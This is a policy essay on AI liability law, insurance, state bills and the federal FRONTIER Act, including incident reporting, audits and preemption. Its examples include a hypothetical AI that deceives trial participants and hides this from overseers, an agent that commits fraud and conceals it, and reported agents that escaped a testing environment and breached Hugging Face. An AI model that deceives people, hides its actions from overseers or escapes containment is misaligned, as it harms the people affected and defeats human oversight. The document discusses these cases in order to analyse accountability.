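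This works only if there are many small failures for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which would bankrupt the developer in the earlier example. Weil accepts this limit, and if small failures turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) applies punitive damages to a hypothetical AI system that runs a drug trial. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages.

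Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula:

punitive award = expected unpayable harm × plaintiff's share of the payable harm × strength of the link

The link is strong if precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the drug trial, each participant suffers a hundredth of the compensable harm. The award is $20 million if the link has average strength, which is assigned a value of 1, and $10 million if it is half as strong.

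This formula discourages developers from preventing only the small failures that get them sued. If a developer halved injuries without reducing the risk of catastrophe, the remaining victims would share the same $2 billion. But Weil concedes that a developer could avoid punitive damages altogether by eliminating every small failure. It could also avoid them by hiding failures, so the plan would work better with mandatory incident reports.

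The hardest number to estimate is the expected unpayable harm. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could examine particular routes to catastrophe and estimate whether a model is capable of each and how likely it would be to take it. The estimate should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model. Honest experts might still differ by a factor of 100. In the first example, lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would reduce the punitive award from $100 million to $1 million.

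Weil replies that every AI risk policy relies on some estimate like this, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can use a rough estimate to decide whether to require a test, whereas a jury would have to turn it into a precise sum of money.

### The Supreme Court's limit on punitive damages

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement for these cases, a change that state courts or legislatures could make. Legislatures might also have to lift caps on punitive damages, such as Florida's, which the business groups want the appeals court to apply more strictly to Tesla.

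The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a Utah jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had refused to settle claims against one of its customers. The customer's compensation was $1 million. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Under that guidance, the developer that caused a $1 million loss would probably owe no more than about $9 million in punitive damages, 9% of what Weil's method requires.

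The court left room for higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes only a small financial loss. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it had upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. This is the closest precedent for Weil's idea, but the defendant in *TXO* had acted in bad faith, while Weil wants even careful developers to pay punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also said that the potential harm it had considered in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, but nearly all the harm from a trillion-dollar catastrophe would fall on other people.

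Weil acknowledges that courts dislike punitive damages that are high multiples of a plaintiff's loss, and he considers legislation a more likely route than court decisions. A legislature can remove the recklessness requirement, but it can't override the Supreme Court's reading of due process. A legislature might do better to create a separate civil penalty for the risk, payable to the state. Developers would challenge the penalty too, because the Constitution bans excessive fines, but its size would not depend on a ratio to one plaintiff's loss. It would also avoid paying $20 million to someone with a $100,000 injury.

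### What compulsory insurance would add

Before deploying a dangerous model, a developer would need enough liability insurance or enough money of its own to cover claims under Weil's proposal. The required amount would rise with the model's dangerous abilities. Victims would be more likely to get paid, and the developer would face a cost when it released the model rather than years later when it lost a lawsuit. The insurer would also judge the risk independently, which is useful if the developer's executives are too optimistic.

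Insurance can't replace liability. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticized the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a developer owes its victims nothing, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge more to cover a dangerous model.

An insurer of frontier models would have no record of past claims, so it would have to set prices from tests, expert judgment and a wide margin for error. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover for one year, and experts put the chance of a claim for the full amount between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The expected cost is between $1 million and $10 million, and a cautious insurer would charge at least the higher figure. If the developer improved its containment and the insurer concluded from outside tests that the chance was no more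 than 1 in 500, the expected cost would be at most $2 million. The prospect of a lower premium would give the developer a good reason to pay for both the improvement and the tests.

Insurers have played this role before. In the 19th century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company employed engineers to inspect the boilers it insured for faults. But boilers usually explode one at a time, while a flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

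In 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk, which supplies standard policy forms to American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use such exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that some insurers had gone further, with "absolute" exclusions for any use or development of AI.

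The law firm Fenwick notes that some insurers offer explicit AI cover, though exclusions are more common. Munich Re, for example, has insured companies against the poor performance of AI systems since 2018, which is very different from covering a developer against a catastrophe. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants government help to build a stronger insurance market.

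The exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, so they don't prove that frontier developers are uninsurable. But if a legislature required a large policy now, only companies rich enough to cover the risk themselves might be able to release a model. The legislature could start with a smaller requirement and raise it as insurers gained experience.

The punitive damages and insurance parts of Weil's plan also conflict in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state does not allow insurance for punitive damages. Unless the legislature changed that, insurers there would have no financial stake in punitive awards for near misses, which represent the risk Weil most wants insurers to examine.

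### Capping or sharing the largest losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but capped their liability for an accident. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond it. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody can write rules that would guarantee the safety of much more capable AI.

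A proposal described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies share any damages that one of them can't pay. Riskier companies would pay more, as riskier banks do for federal deposit insurance, under a formula that might use computing power and AI revenue. This would provide money for victims of a catastrophe. Weil's punitive damages go to victims of earlier, smaller accidents, and the developer might be unable to pay the victims of a later catastrophe. However, computing power and revenue are poor measures of safety, so a careful company could pay as much as a careless one of the same size. A loss of several trillion dollars might also exceed what all the companies together could pay.

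### State bills

Weil helped design Rhode Island's SB 358, which Senator Victoria Gu introduced in February 2025. Representative Lauren Carson had introduced a companion bill in January. Gu told What's Up Newp (2025) that the legislation "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI" that the user never intended.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user has no reasonable way to know, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under SB 358, the victims would have to prove that the conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then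 be liable even if it had been careful.

Some torts require a particular state of mind. If a jury would infer that state of mind from a human's conduct, the bill would let the jury presume it from the same conduct by an AI, unless the developer proved otherwise. This would help with the Hugging Face breach, where the main problem is that no human intended the attack. But the bill's title refers to "individuals" injured by AI, so Hugging Face might not have been able to sue. The bill would not have helped Joshi, because the gunman intended the shooting. It would not have helped the Raines either, because it covers only people who were not using the AI.

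On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding SB 358 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). A House committee had done the same with Carson's bill in February, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). Neither bill appears to have received a vote in the full chamber. A New York bill, A8833, would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to non-users. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists its introduction in June 2025 and its return to committee in January 2026. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

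In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for other states. It would apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to companies whose most powerful AI systems cause catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove what happened inside a developer's laboratory. But a rule limited to catastrophes is weakest when the damage is more than the developer can pay, which is why Weil wants to act on smaller failures.

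### Objections and replies

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, criticized SB 358 in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). He thinks it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because society has not settled its norms for AI and judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways. Weil answered that disagreement about the risks is a reason to prefer liability. Regulators have to decide in advance how dangerous AI is. Under strict liability, a developer pays little if its systems do little harm, and courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care. Weil's answer is good for compensation but weak for near-miss awards, because a jury would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, which is one of the things experts disagree about most.

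Frazier also worries that small companies could not afford to follow dozens of different state laws. Weil replies that strict liability does not require specific precautions, so developers have the same task in every state, which is to make their systems safe enough. He is right that this would reduce paperwork, but states could still differ over who can sue and for how much, and one large judgment could bankrupt a small company. Limiting the rule to large models, as the New York bill does, would protect most start-ups.

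Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor, told Axios that negligence law can still push AI companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. He predicts that courts will not impose strict liability on technology they consider useful. This is plausible, especially in states that follow an older version of the test for abnormally dangerous activities, which weighs an activity's value to the community. The newer version Weil quotes does not list that factor, and courts already hold blasters strictly liable even though blasting is useful. Weil's proposal also does not depend on persuading judges, because a legislature could impose strict liability directly.

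Strict liability could also stop a useful model from reaching the market. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in harm, but the developer would earn only $1 billion from it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would not release the model, and society would lose a net benefit of $8 billion. Weil would reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes instead of excusing the harm. This would work only if Congress also created a subsidy of about the right size, which a liability law would not require it to do.

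A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a July 2026 forum post, points out that strict liability weakens a company's incentive not to investigate its model's risks. The company pays whether or not its own tests show carelessness, so it has more reason to run them. However, Weil's punitive damages would partly restore the incentive not to investigate, because test results that revealed a risk of catastrophe could increase the award.

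Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Weil disagrees, but he does not think liability is enough on its own. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but complains that opponents of regulation now use liability as an argument against regulating. Weil's work gives those opponents limited support, because he would supplement liability with public funding for safety research, treaties to enforce judgments against foreign developers and perhaps direct rules for open models.

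Weil thinks the developer of an open model could plausibly be liable if someone used a modified copy to build a biological weapon. But if the release instead helped competitors catch up, and another company then rushed out a dangerous model, he accepts that the victims could not realistically sue the open model's developer, even though the release had increased the risk.

Strict liability also does not solve the problem of causation. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. The families suing over suicides would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

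## The FRONTIER Act, independent audits and the fight over state law

Weil relies mainly on liability rather than government checks before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, is the most detailed plan in Congress for checking AI companies in advance. It would require safety reports and outside audits from developers of the most capable models, and let the Commerce Department halt a model in an emergency. It would also stop states from imposing their own rules on some of the same subjects, and much of the argument about the bill is over whether to accept those limits on state law in exchange for federal oversight.

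### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released for comment on 4 June. The draft's 45 sections also covered subjects such as AI lessons in schools and labor-market data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a compromise in which Obernolte, who had long wanted to override state AI laws, accepted real federal oversight, and Trahan accepted the override.

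Eight days later, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock, who writes for the research group LawAI, objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and that the company got no due process. He takes no firm view on whether the decision was wise.

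Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote the sections on advanced models as a separate bill. They introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI had admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. The bill's announcement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentioned an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment."

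### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, gives larger developers more duties. The dollar amounts below are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
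| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

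*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, says about five companies would be in the top tier. It also points out that under the June draft, a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any of these duties. The July bill partly fixes this, because its lowest tier has no revenue test. But both upper tiers have a revenue test as well as a spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion and earned nothing would still be exempt from the framework and the audits.

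The compute threshold is the same as in California's SB 53, so it would also exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme and could raise the threshold but not lower it. That seems backward, because as training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a regulator is more likely to need to lower the threshold.

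Companies would still write their own safety frameworks, as they do in California, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements. Bullock thinks such federal rulemaking would be a real improvement. He says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

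### Reporting the Hugging Face breach

The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The June draft had allowed 15 days for most incidents.

The more important difference is that California's SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or gets hurt, while the FRONTIER Act counts it even if no one does. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, if the models involved were above the compute threshold.

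The deadline for the report is less clear. The 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the bill does not define "loss of control." OpenAI could say that the period began on 20 July, when staff connected the agents to Hugging Face, which would have made the report due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. But if the period began in late May, when a team noticed that agents had reached the internet, officials might have had about six weeks' warning before the break-in.

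The reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could sign up to receive them, which would help an investigator such as California's Rob Bonta, but the public would see only combined figures once a year from 2028. The bill would not require a developer to tell the victims, some of whom, as in Anthropic's case, may not have noticed the break-in.

### Penalties and emergency orders

Breaking the disclosure, audit or reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. If OpenAI filed an incident report 30 days late, the maximum penalty would be $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Even $30 million is less than one day of OpenAI's reported revenue in 2025. The US Attorney General could sue for the penalty, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.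 Victims would get none of the money and no new right to sue.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

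The developer could ask the department for a hearing and challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through these emergency powers. That would make it harder to repeat the action against Fable 5, though officials might give a different reason.

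An emergency order would have been hard to justify in July. The bill uses SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the breach at Hugging Face fell far below them. The Secretary would have needed evidence that the same agents were about to do something much worse.

### Independent verification

The annual audit would check whether a large developer follows its own framework. For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the framework and the safety work behind it are good enough. It would have access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would examine both internal use and public releases. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

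Under the bill's definition, safety work would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence but is easier to satisfy. Suppose a model has $10 billion in expected benefits and $2 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that harm. Under Hand's formula, omitting the safeguard is plainly negligent, because spending $100 million would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. Under the bill, the model could pass without the safeguard, because its expected benefits already exceed its expected harm.

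The bill also does not list rejecting a verifier's recommendation as a punishable violation, although a developer would have to answer each report and describe what it planned to do. Bullock found a similar weakness in the June draft. The emergency powers now cover the worst cases, and the Under Secretary could write rules on when a company must correct a problem. A clear penalty in the statute would be safer because, as Bullock warns, courts have recently been skeptical when agencies read their powers broadly.

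Another difficulty is that the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Illinois's new law also lets companies hire their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities. The FRONTIER Act's main protection against this is the verifier's license, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if the verifier lost its independence or passed models that turned out to be inadequately protected. But with only about five customers, a verifier that lost one might lose much of its income.

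*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that government officials should instead do the checking first and hand it over gradually, because no private market for this work exists yet. Under the more detailed plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would choose some verifiers, but the government would assign others, so a company could not rely entirely on a lenient one. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so a shortage of qualified applicants would delay the whole requirement.

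Government evaluation also has a weakness, which is staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if the center missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the center had enough staff. The institute still thinks government evaluations could be faster and more independent than private ones, because there are only about five leading laboratories.

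The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that then caused $2 billion in property damage, the owners could not sue the verifier, although the bill does not give the developer the same immunity. Few firms would accept the work without some protection, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But a cap on damages or compulsory insurance would still give victims some compensation.

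### California's SB 813 and the safe harbor

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would then have helped a developer defend itself in suits over injury or property damage. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Virginia considered a licensing system for verifiers in 2026 but, according to FPF, ordered only a study.

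The main argument for a safe harbor is that negligence law is uncertain for AI. A developer now learns what counted as reasonable care years after releasing a model, from a jury that has probably never seen a safety test. A certifying body could publish its standards in advance, hire people who understand the technology, and revise the standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Companies whose usual practices would not earn a certificate would also have a reason to improve them.

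How much certification would hurt victims depends on the kind of protection it gives developers. If it were a complete defense, the man who took ten times his dose of heart medicine would lose his case even if he proved that any careful company would have added a dose check. If it only created a presumption of reasonable care, he could still win by proving carelessness, which a negligence plaintiff has to do anyway. A presumption would hurt victims less, but it would also give developers less reason to seek certification.

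A complete defense also weakens the incentive to fix problems that appear after certification. Suppose a certified developer discovers a flaw that is likely to cause $5 million in harm and would cost $2 million to repair. Under ordinary negligence law, it could owe the $5 million, so it should repair the flaw. With full protection, it would save money by doing nothing, unless the certifying body found out and withdrew the certificate. If certifying bodies competed for customers, the least demanding might attract the most business, and victims would bear the resulting losses.

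A court can already treat an outside audit as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that a company took care. This gives a careful company some credit while still letting the victim sue. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise wants liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, as a backstop to other rules.

### Stronger powers in the Senate

Senate negotiators have discussed going further than the House bill. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported on 11 September that the negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce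 their own laws on some of these risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

A duty of care could matter more to victims than any of the reporting rules. A plaintiff could cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence even if Congress created no new right to sue. But much depends on the wording, because Congress could let only the government enforce the duty, or declare that companies that met it owed nothing more under state law. No text had appeared by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a dispute over who should run the safety tests.

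The power to block a release would also need a standard for when officials can use it. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophe, which few models will pose on the day they come out. A lower standard would let officials act earlier, but they could delay a useful model on weak evidence or punish a company the administration disliked. Court review would limit those risks, though a company could fall months behind its competitors while it waited.

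The talks soon stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, said he had no agreement with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and that the committee could not take up a bill before the election.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks on 7 October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September she had said that meaningful legislation would require experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or the development of biological or nuclear weapons. These laboratories already do classified weapons research, so they can test for dangers that a private verifier might not be allowed to study. Their expertise is less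 obvious in judging whether a company contains its own agents properly, which was the problem at OpenAI.

### Preemption as a dispute over accountability

Congress can override state law, and the technology industry has long asked it to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to FPF. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the White House has also asked Congress to act. It says states should not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon," but should keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

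The June draft would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock thought its federal rules were the best anyone had proposed, but that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. He expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California could not get around federal control of slaughterhouses by banning the sale of the meat instead. By the same reasoning, courts might block a state law about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

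Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. He expects AI's risks to grow quickly, and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A three-year ban would have stopped states from responding from 2027 through 2029, and might have left the country with rules designed for 2026. He said he would accept a one-for-one exchange of state rules on catastrophic risk for federal rules on the same subjects.

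The July bill comes close to that. It would block only state requirements about catastrophic risk that govern what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI praised the narrower preemption but still wanted improvements, according to Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional announcements.

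The narrower wording makes a large difference to people harmed by AI. Negligence and product liability are general laws, so the suits by the Raines, the Adams estate and Tiru Chabba's widow could continue. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming their AI, concerns none of the three subjects and would probably survive too. The main losses would be the central parts of SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

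The July bill's preemption of state law has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years. It would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. For several months, a company might have no duty to report some incidents to either level of government. Congress could fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal requirements begin.

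ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to any override of state safeguards and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report a critical safety incident, but the bill would not protect employees from being fired for doing so. SB 53's protections for employees might survive, because the override concerns reports by developers, not by their staff.

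The sponsors want uniform standards to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The patchwork is a modest burden now, since the three state laws are similar and apply to a few very rich companies. It could become a serious burden if many states demanded different tests before release. Bullock makes a better argument for a federal system, which is that only the federal government has the staff, money and access to secrets that this kind of oversight may need.

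That argument supports federal rules, but Congress could pass them without forbidding stricter state ones. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September and published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, binding safety standards set by the government, and compulsory independent audits. Federal environmental law often sets such minimums. Under a federal minimum, a company would have to follow the strictest state's rules, which supporters of a single rule want to avoid.

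The disagreement is partly about what happens if the federal government doesn't use its power to act. The FTC canceled its order against Rytr within about a year, after the agency's leadership changed. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the new system, has generally been skeptical about AI safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act guards against inaction by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. However, a state would have to halt its case if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, and a lenient federal settlement could end the case. States also could not strengthen a weak federal rule. A federal minimum that states could exceed would protect the public better from a passive administration, but a single standard would be cheaper for companies and easier to apply.

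### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have left committee by early December, and it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that President Trump, who favors light regulation, could veto any AI bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Trump can therefore demand limits on state law in return for his signature, and Democrats can refuse to pass a bill that overrides too much of it. A narrow exchange like the one in the FRONTIER Act looks more likely to succeed than a broad ban on state laws or strong federal rules with no preemption, but the new Congress may pass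 no AI bill.
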